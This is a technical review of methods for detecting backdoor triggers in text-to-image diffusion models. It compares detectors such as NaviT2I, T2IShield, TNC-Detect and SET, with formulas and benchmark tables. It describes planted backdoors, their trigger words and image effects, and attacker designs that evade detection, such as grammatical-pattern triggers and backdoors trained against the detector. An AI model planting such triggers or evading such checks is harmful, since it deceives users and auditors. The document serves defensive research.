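Here t counts denoising steps, and the Frobenius norm, marked F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The researchers then subtract the average change in the other tokens' maps from the change in the end-of-sequence token's map. A positive result means the end-of-sequence map is changing faster than the others on average.

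Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps and used attention maps of 16 × 16 locations. For one type of backdoor, they compared 1,500 prompts containing a trigger with 1,500 clean ones. The map for the end-of-sequence token, which summarizes the prompt, changed more slowly when the prompt contained a trigger. They suggest that attention normally shifts from this token to the individual words, and that a trigger slows the shift.

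The measurement alone can't confirm that explanation. The Frobenius norm of the change grows with the attention a token receives, so a token with twice the weight everywhere shows twice the change for the same relative shift. The start token, which receives most of the attention in Stable Diffusion 1.5, could strongly affect the average used as the comparison for the end-of-sequence token. Dividing each change by the size of the map would help distinguish maps that change slowly from maps with small values.

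A more elaborate version of the method treats the maps as points in a graph, with stronger connections between similar maps, and uses a differential equation to describe how they influence one another. The researchers prove that this system settles, and they present measurements with the expected sign as further validation. But the equation guarantees that sign for any set of attention maps, so the measurements don't show that attention in a real model behaves this way. The speed at which the system settles does depend on the maps, and it varied most within roughly the first 10 steps.

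Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. It compares two sets of weights that each add up to one, such as a location's attention to all the tokens at two adjacent steps. With p and q as the two sets and m as their average,

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ)

It is zero when the sets are identical and at most ln 2, so its range doesn't depend on the number of tokens. They also describe single steps, for example by the entropy of the attention weights, which is high when a location spreads its attention over many tokens. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, they record joint attention, so a drop in attention to a word may mean only that the image tokens are receiving more.

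### How predicted noise changes between steps

An outside auditor may not have access to a company's model weights. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, propose that the company provide a log of the predicted noise at each step. The auditor then calculates the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions, where n is the number of values in the latent:

TNC(t) = (1 / n) · ‖ε̂ₜ − ε̂ₜ₋₁‖²

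TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, although a high value means less consistency. With DDIM, when the predicted noise changes from one step to the next, the estimate of the clean image changes by that amount times the new σ. TNC therefore shows how much the estimate has just changed, but a change of a given size in the estimate produces a much smaller value at high noise.

Wang, Gu and colleagues used 50 steps of DDPM, which adds fresh noise after each step. The network must also predict this noise, so its prediction changes even when its estimate of the clean image doesn't. Stable Diffusion's noise schedule implies that the fresh noise alone gives a TNC of about 0.2 after the first step. TNC values from DDPM and DDIM are therefore not comparable.

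In their tests, clean prompts also varied more at early steps than at late ones. A cut-off of three standard deviations above the clean average flagged too many clean prompts at late steps, while a cut-off of six missed anomalies at early steps. They therefore calculate the average and standard deviation separately for each step, from 500 clean prompts, and vary the cut-off.

Li and colleagues measured how much attention, the latent and the predicted noise changed between adjacent steps for 1,000 clean prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The prompts had different subjects, but their curves closely resembled the average. The researchers saw similar regularity on Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-Alpha and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Most of the change between adjacent steps therefore seems to come from denoising itself, so only a departure from the average clean curve can reveal anything about a particular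 prompt.

Li and colleagues also had to put attention, latent and noise measurements on a common scale. They subtract the median for clean prompts from each measurement and divide the result by the typical distance from that median. They then divide each of the three groups by the square root of its number of measurements, so that a group doesn't dominate just because it is larger. A similar adjustment for each layer would address the scale problem in activation variation.

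### Looking for recognisable features

All of these measures show how much something changes but not what the change means. A sparse autoencoder can help with this. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's output h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ b + f₁ · d₁ + f₂ · d₂ + …

Training finds the directions d and the constant b, and keeps most of the strengths f at zero for any given input. If a direction is active mainly on faces or on sky, a researcher can label it accordingly and see where in the image it is active at each step.

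In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained such autoencoders on the internal activations of Stable Diffusion. Even before the first denoising step was complete, the locations of the active features predicted the final composition surprisingly well. Changing features in the early steps could alter the composition. In the middle steps it could still alter the style, and in the last steps it affected only small details of texture.

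The interventions are stronger evidence than the predictions because they show that the features affect the image. But neither separates the prompt's effect from that of the starting noise. Much of the layout depends on the noise, so a composition that can be predicted from the features may depend little on the prompt. Comparing the active features for two prompts with the same starting noise would isolate the prompt's effect. Feature labels can also be misleading, because a feature labeled "sky" from a set of example images may respond to something else in other images.

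### Direct and inherited effects

At step 1, two runs with the same starting noise have identical latents, so any difference inside the network is a direct effect of the prompt. By step 10 the latents themselves differ. Let F(z, c) be any internal value of the network for latent z and prompt c, and let z′ be the latent that prompt c′ has produced by then. The total difference has two parts:

F(z′, c′) − F(z, c) = [F(z, c′) − F(z, c)] + [F(z′, c′) − F(z, c′)]

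The first bracket is the direct effect of changing the text at this step. The second is the effect of the text at earlier steps, passed on through the latent. Feeding both prompts to the network with the same latent measures the first effect, but comparing two complete runs gives only the sum of the two effects. This is a better reason to measure at step 1 than Zhai and colleagues' theorem.

Li and colleagues describe the inherited part with a bound. If eₜ is the gap between a clean and a triggered run at step t, and rₜ is the new disturbance that the trigger adds at that step, then

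‖eₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Lₜ · ‖eₜ‖ + ‖rₜ‖

where Lₜ limits how much normal denoising can enlarge a gap. They use this to argue for following the whole run instead of a single step. The bound permits early disturbances to persist or grow but doesn't show that they do, since a gap shrinks whenever Lₜ is below 1 and nothing new is added.

Holding the latent fixed doesn't entirely remove the influence of earlier steps. A small noise difference at step 40 may mean that the network isn't using the text, or that earlier steps have already produced what the text describes.

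A large internal change also does not necessarily alter the picture. Yi and colleagues' key swap left the images close to the original prompt, and DiT-XL's predictions with and without the class differed most after the class had been settled. A small change can have a large effect if it comes while the image could still become either of two kinds. Researchers therefore have to make an internal change deliberately and compare the finished images to find out whether it matters.

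The access and the number of steps that each measure requires differ considerably:

| Measure | Access needed | Steps needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron coverage | Outputs of neurons throughout the network, with and without one token | 1, though Zhai and colleagues followed it through the whole run |
| Activation variation | Outputs of the chosen layers and the encoded prompts | 1, with one pass for the full prompt and one per masked word (about 7 passes for an MS-COCO caption) |
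| Text-conditional noise difference | Noise predictions with and without the prompt | 1 or more, with no extra passes if guidance is on |
| Mutual information | The same predictions for noisy versions of real captioned images | Many noise levels, outside an ordinary run |
| Change in attention maps | Attention weights for each token | At least 2; the simpler method of Wang, Zhang and colleagues uses the first 5 of 50 |
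| Change in predicted noise | Logs of predicted noise and comparison runs with clean prompts, but no model weights | At least 2 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Outputs of the chosen layers and an autoencoder trained on them | 1 |

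## How can the first step expose a backdoor trigger?

Zhai and colleagues designed a detector called NaviT2I for text-to-image models that come from unknown sources and may contain a backdoor. The user doesn't know the trigger but can inspect the network's internal values and has some harmless prompts for comparison. NaviT2I masks the words of a prompt one at a time and checks, after a single denoising step, whether one word affects the network far more than the others do.

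### Triggers stand out early

The idea came from the neuron coverage measurements described earlier. Masking a trigger changed the network's activity more than masking an ordinary word did, mainly in the early steps.

The gap was largest for Rickrolling, which alters the text encoder, and VillanDiffusion, which alters the U-Net. In these tests, both replaced the entire image when the trigger appeared, and masking any other word in a triggered prompt changed almost nothing. The gap was smaller for BadT2I, which changed one patch of the image, and EvilEdit, which swapped one object for another. With those two, the ordinary words in a triggered prompt still affected the network.

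In a second test, Zhai and colleagues checked whether a trigger also affects the image early. They gave a backdoored model two versions of a prompt during one 50-step run, one with the trigger and one without. The finished image followed whichever version came first, even when that version was used for fewer steps. They show this for BadT2I and Rickrolling with example images and give no counts, but it suggests that these triggers have the same timing as the ordinary words in the prompt-switching experiments.

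Neither test shows that step 1 is better than a slightly later step, such as step 3. Zhai and colleagues cite their theorem to support using step 1, but as explained earlier, it limits the prompt's influence only at low noise. Their practical reason is stronger. To measure activity at a later step, the detector would have to run every earlier step for the full prompt and for each masked version.

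### Scoring a prompt

NaviT2I first lists the content words of the prompt. It skips very common words because a backdoor triggered by one of them would activate so often that users would notice it. For each content word, it makes a copy of the prompt with that word masked. It then runs the first denoising step on the original prompt and on every copy.

Each word then gets the value V defined earlier, its activation variation divided by how far masking it moves the encoded prompt. The score of the whole prompt compares the highest value with the typical low ones:

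S = max(V) / mean(V′)

V′ contains only the values below the 75th percentile. If five words have the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, the 75th percentile is 1.1. The three values below it average 0.9, so the score is 4.0 / 0.9 = 4.4. If the last value is 1.2 instead of 4.0, the average stays at 0.9 and the score drops to 1.3.

Leaving the top values out of the average raises the score when a trigger consists of two tokens. An attacker usually makes a backdoor depend on all of its trigger's tokens so that it doesn't go off by accident. Masking either token then disables the backdoor, so both get high values. With values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 3.8 and 4.0, the formula gives a score of 4.2, while dividing by the average of all six would give 2.1. In practice the choice hardly affected detection, probably because a plain average also lowers the scores of clean prompts. Average AUROC was 96.0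 with a plain average and 96.3 with the 75th percentile.

The score is a ratio within one prompt, so high overall activity alone does not make a prompt suspicious.

The last ingredient is a threshold. The defender scores some clean prompts, calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ (here a spread of scores, not a noise level), and flags any new prompt with

S > μ + 1.2 · σ

If clean prompts averaged 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold would be 1.98. The example scoring 4.4 would be above it, and the one scoring 1.3 would be below. Setting the threshold this way requires no examples of triggered prompts, which the owner of a suspicious model wouldn't have.

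Zhai and colleagues chose the factor 1.2 because it gave the highest average accuracy, 89.3 per cent, on the same backdoors they used for testing. This is slightly circular, but other factors did nearly as well. Their table lists an average of 77.0 per cent for a factor of 1.5, although the eight accuracies in that row average 88.3.

### Two earlier detectors

Zhai and colleagues compared NaviT2I with the two text-to-image backdoor detectors they knew of. Both look for signs that the trigger controls the whole image.

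In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with cross-attention maps averaged over all 50 denoising steps. In a clean prompt, each word's map tends to cover the part of the image the word describes. In a prompt with a trigger, they saw the other words' maps take on the shape of the trigger's map, which they called assimilation.

T2IShield has two versions. The simpler one, Frobenius Norm Threshold Truncation (FTT), measures how far each of the L maps lies from the average map M̄:

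F = (1/L) · Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖_F

In a simple example, an image has four locations and a prompt has two words, "bird" and "branch". If all the attention for "bird" is at the first location and all the attention for "branch" is at the last, each word's attention map lies 0.71 from the average of the two maps, so F is 0.71. If a trigger makes the two maps identical, F is zero. On real maps, Wang and colleagues flagged every prompt with F below 2.5.

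Covariance Discriminant Analysis (CDA) retains more of the maps' structure. It compresses each map to 20 numbers, calculates how these numbers vary together across the words of the prompt, and passes the result to a linear classifier. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 prompts with triggers.

Wang and colleagues tested both versions, CDA and FTT, on Stable Diffusion 1.4 against only two attacks, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that had a trigger. CDA averaged 88.9 per cent and FTT 86.5. The test prompts used different triggers from the training prompts, but the same two types of attack. When they trained CDA on VillanDiffusion alone, its F1 on Rickrolling fell from 90.8 to 79.7, which suggests it might not transfer well to new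 kinds of backdoor.

The second detector, *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024), uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It adds random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the end of a prompt, generates an image for each version and measures how similar the images are, using CLIP's image vectors. The added phrases should make the images differ for a clean prompt, but the images stay alike if a trigger forces the model to produce one particular picture. UFID flags a prompt when the average similarity exceeds a cut-off, which is based by default on 20 clean prompts.

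### Results on eight backdoors

Zhai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1,000 MS-COCO captions per backdoor, half of them with a trigger. Two of the backdoors react only to particular objects, so for these they chose captions that mention a cat or a car and, among those with a trigger, kept only the ones that activated the backdoor. This filtering is reasonable for a safety check, since a trigger that does nothing needs no detection, but it probably makes the test easier.

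The table shows AUROC for each detector.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Effect on the image | T2IShield, FTT | T2IShield, CDA | UFID | NaviT2I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rickrolling, whole image | Foreign character resembling "o" | A whale leaping out of the water | 95.4 | 94.1 | 72.9 | 99.9 |
| Rickrolling, style | Foreign character resembling "O" | Style of a Rembrandt painting | 50.3 | 80.2 | 69.1 | 99.8 |
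| BadT2I, one token | Invisible character | One patch changes | 51.2 | 62.1 | 47.6 | 97.0 |
| BadT2I, sentence | "I like this photo." | One patch changes | 48.7 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 89.7 |
| VillanDiffusion, one token | "kitty" | Picture of a hacker | 84.8 | 92.6 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| VillanDiffusion, two tokens | "mignneko" | Picture of a hacker | 85.0 | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Personalisation | "* car" | A chow chow dog instead of a car | 63.0 | 68.5 | 64.0 | 99.8 |
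| EvilEdit | "beautiful cat" | A zebra instead of a cat | 51.2 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 85.5 |
| Average | | | 66.2 | 78.0 | 69.3 | 96.3 |

NaviT2I did best or tied for best on every backdoor, using about seven network passes per caption and without generating an image. Its weakest result was on EvilEdit, where a clean prompt scored higher than a triggered one in about one of every seven random pairs. With the threshold fixed in advance, its accuracy on EvilEdit was 71.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

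Most of NaviT2I's lead comes from backdoors that leave much of the image unchanged. On the three backdoors that replace the whole image, NaviT2I averaged 99.6 and CDA 94.9. On the other five, NaviT2I averaged 94.4, CDA 67.9 and UFID 57.2.

Zhai and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with captions from Flickr, another collection of photographs, for the six backdoors that work with any caption. The results were almost the same, with NaviT2I averaging 97.0, CDA 74.4 and UFID 63.0. When the researchers kept the threshold from the first experiment, accuracy fell by only one point, to 88.3 per cent, so the threshold also works for similar captions.

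### Why partial changes defeat the earlier detectors

T2IShield and UFID both assume that the rest of the prompt no longer matters once the trigger is present, a property Zhai and colleagues call trigger dominance. The neuron coverage measurements show that this assumption holds for whole-image backdoors but not for BadT2I or EvilEdit.

If BadT2I's invisible trigger comes before a caption about a dog next to a couch, the model still has to draw both objects, so their attention maps stay different and T2IShield detects little unusual. If UFID adds "Iron Man" to the caption, the picture can change almost as much as it would without the trigger. Only one patch stays the same, which barely affects the similarity of whole images.

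Chew (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, found separate evidence of T2IShield's weakness. Attention maps showed assimilation in other backdoors, but not in one planted by textual inversion, a personalisation technique that teaches a model a new meaning for a word or phrase. That backdoor made the phrase "beautiful car" produce a chow chow. It resembles the personalisation backdoor in the table, on which CDA reached only 68.5.

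UFID relies on backdoored images being more alike than clean ones. Guan and colleagues found that this fails for BadT2I, whose backdoored images can be as varied as normal ones, so they added a second score for how poorly the image matches its prompt. If a prompt asks for a motorbike and the model draws a bicycle, the mismatch is suspicious even when the images vary. With this addition, AUROC was between 86 and 94 on three types of BadT2I backdoor, though the test had only 100 prompts per type. Zhai and colleagues describe only the basic version in their comparison, so 47.6 may understate how well UFID can perform on BadT2I.

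UFID's AUROC was also higher in the original tests than in the retest for some of the other backdoors. For whole-image Rickrolling, it was about 90 in the original tests and 72.9 in the retest. Guan and colleagues used models and captions from two narrow collections, Pokémon drawings and celebrity faces, while MS-COCO covers a wide range of everyday scenes. This difference in prompts may explain part of the gap, but nobody has tested this directly.

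NaviT2I makes the weaker assumption that one word has an unusually large effect compared with the other words, which can still shape the image. In the dog and couch example, the detector can find a high value for the invisible character even though "dog" and "couch" still have normal values.

### Comparing words instead of prompts

Zhai and colleagues tested BadAct, an existing detector for backdoors in text classifiers, which compares each prompt's activations with those of clean prompts and flags anything unusual. On four of the image backdoors, its average AUROC was 60.7, compared with 95.3 for NaviT2I. On one-token BadT2I it scored 2.0, meaning it ranked almost every triggered prompt as less suspicious than almost every clean one.

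An AUROC that low shows that the activations did differ, since a detector that found no signal would score about 50. But they differed in the opposite direction from the one BadAct expects. Triggered prompts had more concentrated activations than clean prompts, so they looked especially normal. Reversing the scores would fix this for BadT2I but ruin the result on VillanDiffusion, where BadAct reached 97.4 as designed. The defender doesn't know which backdoor the model contains, so they can't choose the right direction. Comparing words within a single prompt avoids this problem.

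How activity is measured also matters. Scoring prompts directly by their neuron coverage gave an average AUROC of 54.5 over the eight backdoors. Scoring them by the largest change in coverage from masking one token raised this to 71.1. NaviT2I reached 96.3, so much of its performance comes from three further changes. It measures the size of each layer's response instead of counting active neurons, it divides by the shift in the embedding, and it compares words. These experiments don't show how much each change contributes.

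NaviT2I scored 99.8 or more on both versions of Rickrolling in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so dividing by the embedding shift did not hide this backdoor in the text encoder.

### Which layers and which step?

Zhai and colleagues repeated the detection with only one part of the U-Net or one type of layer to find where the signal comes from. The values are AUROC at step 1.

| Layers used | EvilEdit | BadT2I, one token | VillanDiffusion, two tokens | Average |
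| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All layers | 85.5 | 97.0 | 99.9 | 94.1 |
| Attention layers only | 87.2 | 94.8 | 99.9 | 94.0 |
| Convolutional layers only | 82.6 | 97.9 | 99.9 | 93.5 |
| Part that shrinks the latent | 88.3 | 75.9 | 99.9 | 88.0 |
| Middle part | 76.3 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 90.9 |
| Part that enlarges the latent | 84.5 | 96.7 | 99.9 | 93.7 |

The VillanDiffusion trigger is equally obvious in every part of the network. BadT2I is hard to detect in the downsampling part, while EvilEdit is easiest to detect there. EvilEdit edits the matrices in the cross-attention layers, which may explain why it is easier to detect in the attention layers than in the convolutional ones.

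Using all layers scores within three points of the best choice for both BadT2I and EvilEdit, though it is the best for neither. It is therefore a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which backdoor to expect. The average for attention layers alone is only 0.1 lower, so recording only those layers would lose little.

NaviT2I's AUROC gradually declined as the measurement moved to later steps of a 50-step run. This is the most direct support for measuring at the first step, because it comes from testing detection, whereas the theorem concerns an ideal model's predictions. However, the result applies to NaviT2I's score, and another measure could work best at a different step.

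### Retests by other groups

Two later studies ran NaviT2I as a baseline for their own detectors. Li and colleagues, whose detector learns how clean runs normally develop, tested NaviT2I on prompts from DiffusionDB, which were written by real Stable Diffusion users. It reached an AUROC of 95.5 on EvilEdit but only 89.1 on Rickrolling. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, by a different group (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), kept to MS-COCO and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured 99.9 for NaviT2I on both Rickrolling and BadT2I but 70.8 on EvilEdit.

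The EvilEdit results thus range from 70.8 to 95.5, and Zhai and colleagues' own result was 85.5. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* doesn't mention removing triggered prompts that failed to set off the backdoor, and its clean prompts were random captions instead of captions about cats. Either difference could have lowered the score. The BadT2I results were closer together. The two retests produced 96.9 and 99.9, while Zhai and colleagues got 97.0 with the one-token trigger and 89.7 with the sentence trigger.

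T2IShield's results varied even more. On BadT2I, its CDA detector scored 99.8 in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* and 62.1 in the one-token test by Zhai and colleagues. CDA is trained on examples of triggered prompts, so its performance can depend heavily on which ones are used. The averages of 78.0 and 96.3 are good evidence that NaviT2I detects a wider range of backdoors, but its exact lead over T2IShield on a particular backdoor is uncertain.

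### Stable Diffusion 3.5

Everything so far concerns U-Nets. Zhai and colleagues also planted the two Rickrolling backdoors in Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion transformer. NaviT2I reached an AUROC of 99.9 and an accuracy of 88.7 per cent on the backdoor that replaces the whole image, and an AUROC of 82.8 and an accuracy of 74.3 per cent on the one that changes the style. Li and colleagues later measured 82.5 for Rickrolling on the same model.

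UFID fell to 48.3 and 54.5, about the level of guessing. Zhai and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 is sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so adding a phrase could alter the images even when the trigger was present. They could not run T2IShield because it is built for U-Net attention maps.

The style backdoor is therefore much harder to detect on this model than on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where NaviT2I scored 99.8. The two models differ in their text encoders, denoising network and training, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes. Because Rickrolling modifies the text encoder, the result shows that a transformer's early activity can reveal a trigger that arrives through the encoded prompt, but not whether it can reveal a backdoor trained into the transformer itself.

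### Attempts to defeat the detector

An attacker who knows how NaviT2I works could try to design a backdoor to evade it, and Zhai and colleagues tested some designs of this kind. Spreading the trigger over several tokens had mixed success. The two-token trigger in their main table was as easy to detect as any other, but the sentence trigger lowered AUROC to 89.7. The sentence backdoor also activated on 7 per cent of clean prompts, which would make it easier for users to notice.

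They then tried a trigger based on a writing style instead of particular words. The backdoor itself worked for only 28.5 per cent of prompts in that style and also activated on 16.3 per cent of clean prompts, so they did not report a detection score for it.

The last test used a version of the one-token BadT2I backdoor trained to escape detection, with several levels of pressure to do so. At the weakest levels, the backdoor still worked every time, and NaviT2I's AUROC was 93.6 or higher, compared with 97.0 for the ordinary version. At stronger levels, the backdoor activated unpredictably, including on clean prompts, and at even higher levels the model produced only noise.

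These tests show that the detector can withstand some attempts to evade it. They are limited evidence of security, because the people who built the detector also designed the attacks, and the most targeted attack used only one type of backdoor. The failed writing-style trigger shows only that this way of planting it did not work.

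## When does the first step miss a trigger?

Zhai and colleagues could not plant a reliable backdoor triggered by writing style, but another group built a reliable one, IBA, that alters the text encoder and activates when a prompt follows a particular grammatical pattern. In tests by Li, Li and colleagues, NaviT2I reached an AUROC of only 54.9 on IBA, close to guessing. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that NaviT2I also did poorly on a personalisation backdoor, with an AUROC of 65.8.

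With IBA, the problem is probably the masking rather than the choice of step. The text encoder's output stays the same throughout sampling, so the U-Net receives the altered prompt from step 1. But the trigger is a grammatical pattern, not a single word. If masking any word breaks the pattern, all the words get similarly high values. If the pattern survives the loss of one word, none of them gets a high value. NaviT2I's score compares the highest value with the typical low ones, so it stays close to normal in both cases.

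Several other detectors do without masking and follow the whole prompt over a number of steps.

### Attention to the end of the prompt

Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, uses the pattern described earlier, in which a trigger slows the changes in the end-of-sequence token's attention map. The simpler version, DAA-I, adds up that token's difference from the other tokens over a few steps and flags a prompt when the total falls below a threshold. DAA-S first uses the graph model mentioned earlier to make the maps influence one another, then computes the same sum.

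Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 50 steps and five types of backdoor with six triggers each. They chose the settings and thresholds on four of the triggers and tested on the other two. The table shows AUROC.

| Backdoor | T2IShield, FTT | T2IShield, CDA | UFID | DAA-I | DAA-S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rickrolling | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 99.8 |
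| VillanDiffusion | 88.9 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| EvilEdit | 57.1 | 64.5 | 53.1 | 78.1 | 80.2 |
| IBA | 94.1 | 81.5 | 65.6 | 95.1 | 97.5 |
| BadT2I, object swap | 59.9 | 50.3 | 70.1 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| Average | 80.0 | 78.3 | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |

DAA-S uses only the first 6 steps and still detects IBA well, so this backdoor does leave an early trace. The method depends on the end-of-sequence token. Replacing it with the start token lowered DAA-S's average AUROC to 64.3.

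The reported F1 scores suggest a much larger advantage for DAA-S, 79.5 against 41.5 for FTT. Much of that gap comes from thresholds. On IBA, FTT had an AUROC of 94.1 but an F1 of 0.7, because its fixed threshold was misplaced and missed almost every triggered prompt. DAA's thresholds came from examples of triggered prompts.

To choose the steps, Wang, Zhang and colleagues varied the start from 0 to 3 and the span from 1 to 9, and calculated F1 on the training triggers. DAA-I did best with a start of 3 and a span of 2 (83.1), and DAA-S with a start of 1 and a span of 5 (83.5). The choice made little difference to DAA-I, which scored between 74.7 and 83.1 in all but one of the 36 combinations. The F1 of DAA-S fell below 1 with a start of 3 and a span of 3 or more.

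The researchers conclude that the anomaly is easiest to detect early, but this test only weakly supports that. The data contained equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so a detector that flags everything would get an F1 of 67 out of 100. A score below 1 therefore suggests that the threshold no longer fits, not that the signal is missing. The latest window also ended at about step 12 of 50, so the test doesn't compare early steps with late ones.

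### Jumps in the predicted noise

Wang, Gu and colleagues' detector, TNC-Detect, measures how much the predicted noise changes between neighbouring steps. It flags a prompt if the change exceeds a limit at any step it monitors:

limit(t) = μₜ + kₜ · sₜ

μₜ and sₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the change at step t for clean prompts. The multiplier kₜ varies from 2.5 to 6:

kₜ = 2.5 + 3.5 · (s_max − sₜ) / (s_max − s_min)

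Suppose the standard deviation ranges from 0.01 to 0.05 over the monitored steps. A step at 0.05 gets a multiplier of 2.5, one at 0.03 gets 4.25, and one at 0.01 gets 6. The rule is therefore stricter at the early steps and more lenient at the later ones, where the standard deviation is smaller. TNC-Detect monitors timesteps from 400 upwards, roughly the first 30 of 50 steps.

Wang, Gu and colleagues compared TNC-Detect with NaviT2I on four models, using separate backdoored versions of each. The table gives AUROC for three of the models, with a dash for combinations they didn't test. On the fourth, Stable Diffusion 1.5, TNC-Detect also scored higher than NaviT2I on all four backdoors tested.

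| Backdoor | SD 1.4, NaviT2I | SD 1.4, TNC-Detect | SDXL, NaviT2I | SDXL, TNC-Detect | SD 3 Medium, NaviT2I | SD 3 Medium, TNC-Detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadT2I, one token | 95.4 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 50.5 | 83.0 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 85.8 | 95.8 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 50.5 | 92.1 |
| VillanDiffusion | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | – | – | – |
| EvilEdit | 74.8 | 80.4 | 55.6 | 65.3 | – | – |
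| Personalisation | 65.8 | 81.3 | 68.6 | 76.1 | – | – |

The researchers attribute NaviT2I's low score on the personalisation backdoor to when the backdoor takes effect. In their curves, it barely changed the predicted noise in the early steps and caused larger jumps in the middle or later ones.

The curves alone are not conclusive, because two effects could hide an early disturbance. A given change in the estimated image produces a much smaller change in predicted noise when σ is high, and clean prompts vary most at the early steps. NaviT2I's weak result at step 1 comes from a different kind of measurement, so it makes the timing explanation more credible.

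The transformer test by Zhai and colleagues used only backdoors in the text encoder. The Stable Diffusion 3 test included BadT2I, which alters the denoising network itself, and NaviT2I did no better than guessing on it. One possible reason is that Stable Diffusion 3 starts from almost pure noise, so its first step may contain less information about the image than Stable Diffusion 1.4's does. Adapting NaviT2I to a different architecture could also have weakened it. TNC-Detect needed adapting too, and on this model it measures changes in the latent instead of the predicted noise.

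Fresh noise from the sampler seems to make TNC-Detect somewhat less accurate. On what appears to be the BadT2I sentence backdoor, its AUROC was 95.8 with DDPM and 99.1 with DDIM. A mismatch in guidance weight has a larger effect. Detection became much worse when the clean baseline used a weight of 7.5 and the tested run used another, so an auditor needs a separate baseline for each weight.

### Repairing only the affected steps

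Wang, Gu and colleagues also used the flagged steps to remove backdoors, which further tests the timing. They retrained each backdoored model to behave normally on a suspicious prompt, but only at the noise levels where TNC-Detect had found anomalies. Those levels covered the first 20 per cent of sampling for BadT2I and the first 60 per cent for EvilEdit and the personalisation backdoor.

After 50 training steps, the sentence version of BadT2I no longer activated. Spreading 50 steps over all noise levels left it active for 41.8 per cent of triggered prompts, and reducing this to 0.3 per cent took 200 steps.

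If training samples noise levels evenly, about 40 of the 200 training steps fall within the first 20 per cent of sampling, close to the 50 that worked when concentrated there. So training on the early denoising steps was probably what removed BadT2I. The wider window used for the other two backdoors suggests that they depend on a longer part of sampling, but the researchers chose that window from the same curves and did not test narrower ones for each backdoor.

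### Predicting the next step

Li, Liu and colleagues extend the case for following the whole run. Their detector, NDDL, summarises the attention, latent and predicted noise at each step. A small network trained on clean runs predicts how that summary will change, and a large prediction error means the run has departed from normal denoising.

NDDL divides part of the run into short windows and uses the one with the highest average error, so a brief disturbance stands out even when the rest of the run is normal. If nine windows have an error of 1 and a tenth has an error of 4, the highest value is 4, while the average over all ten is 1.3.

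The stronger reason to check many steps is that the defender doesn't know when a new disturbance will occur. The paper's theoretical argument is that a trigger's early effects can carry over into later steps, but NDDL makes each prediction from the state the run has actually reached, so its error mainly reflects new disturbances rather than inherited ones.

Their second bound also shows how a small disturbance can go undetected. If the predictor's error on normal transitions is at most η and the trigger adds a disturbance of size r, a clean run has an error of at most η and a triggered run has an error of at least r − η. The bound guarantees a gap between the two errors only when r is greater than 2η.

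### Rescaling the attention scores

SET, the detector in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, deliberately disturbs the network and measures its response. It multiplies the cross-attention scores S by a factor λ before the softmax:

Output = softmax(λ · S) · V

With λ = 1, the layer works as usual. A smaller λ spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, and a larger one concentrates it on the tokens with the highest scores. SET uses five factors (0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20) and records the mean squared difference from the normal output.

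A two-token example shows why going in both directions helps. Suppose the tokens have values 4 and 0, and the first has the higher attention score.

| Lead of the first token's score | Normal output | Change with λ = 0.2 | Change with λ = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.92 | −0.72 | +1.07 |
| 5 | 3.97 | −1.05 | +0.03 |

When one token already has nearly all the attention, concentrating it further changes almost nothing, while spreading it out has a large effect. Comparing the two effects therefore gives some information about how the tokens compete for attention.

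SET repeats the measurement over the first five steps and several layers, and a small network compresses the results. From 1,000 clean prompts, SET learns a centre and a radius that enclose most of them. It scores a new prompt by its squared distance from the centre and flags the prompt if it lies outside the radius. Like NaviT2I, SET needs no triggered examples.

Li, Li and colleagues support the idea with a theorem. When the factor λ is close to 1, the average response is approximately Γ · (λ − 1)², where Γ depends on whether the prompts are clean or triggered. If the two values of Γ differ, the average responses also differ.

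The theorem assumes that difference and doesn't explain why a backdoor would cause it. A difference between averages also doesn't mean that individual prompts are easy to separate. The factors SET uses are far from 1, and the researchers acknowledge that the approximation may not hold there. The most useful part is the warning that the theorem doesn't determine whether triggered prompts respond more or less strongly than clean ones, which can vary by attack.

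On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SET's average AUROC over five backdoors was 95.1, versus 86.0 for DAA-S and 85.0 for NaviT2I. SET scored within 0.3 points of NaviT2I on Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion and BadT2I. Its lead over NaviT2I came mostly from IBA, where it scored 92.9 against 54.9, and also from EvilEdit, where it scored 83.4 against 70.8.

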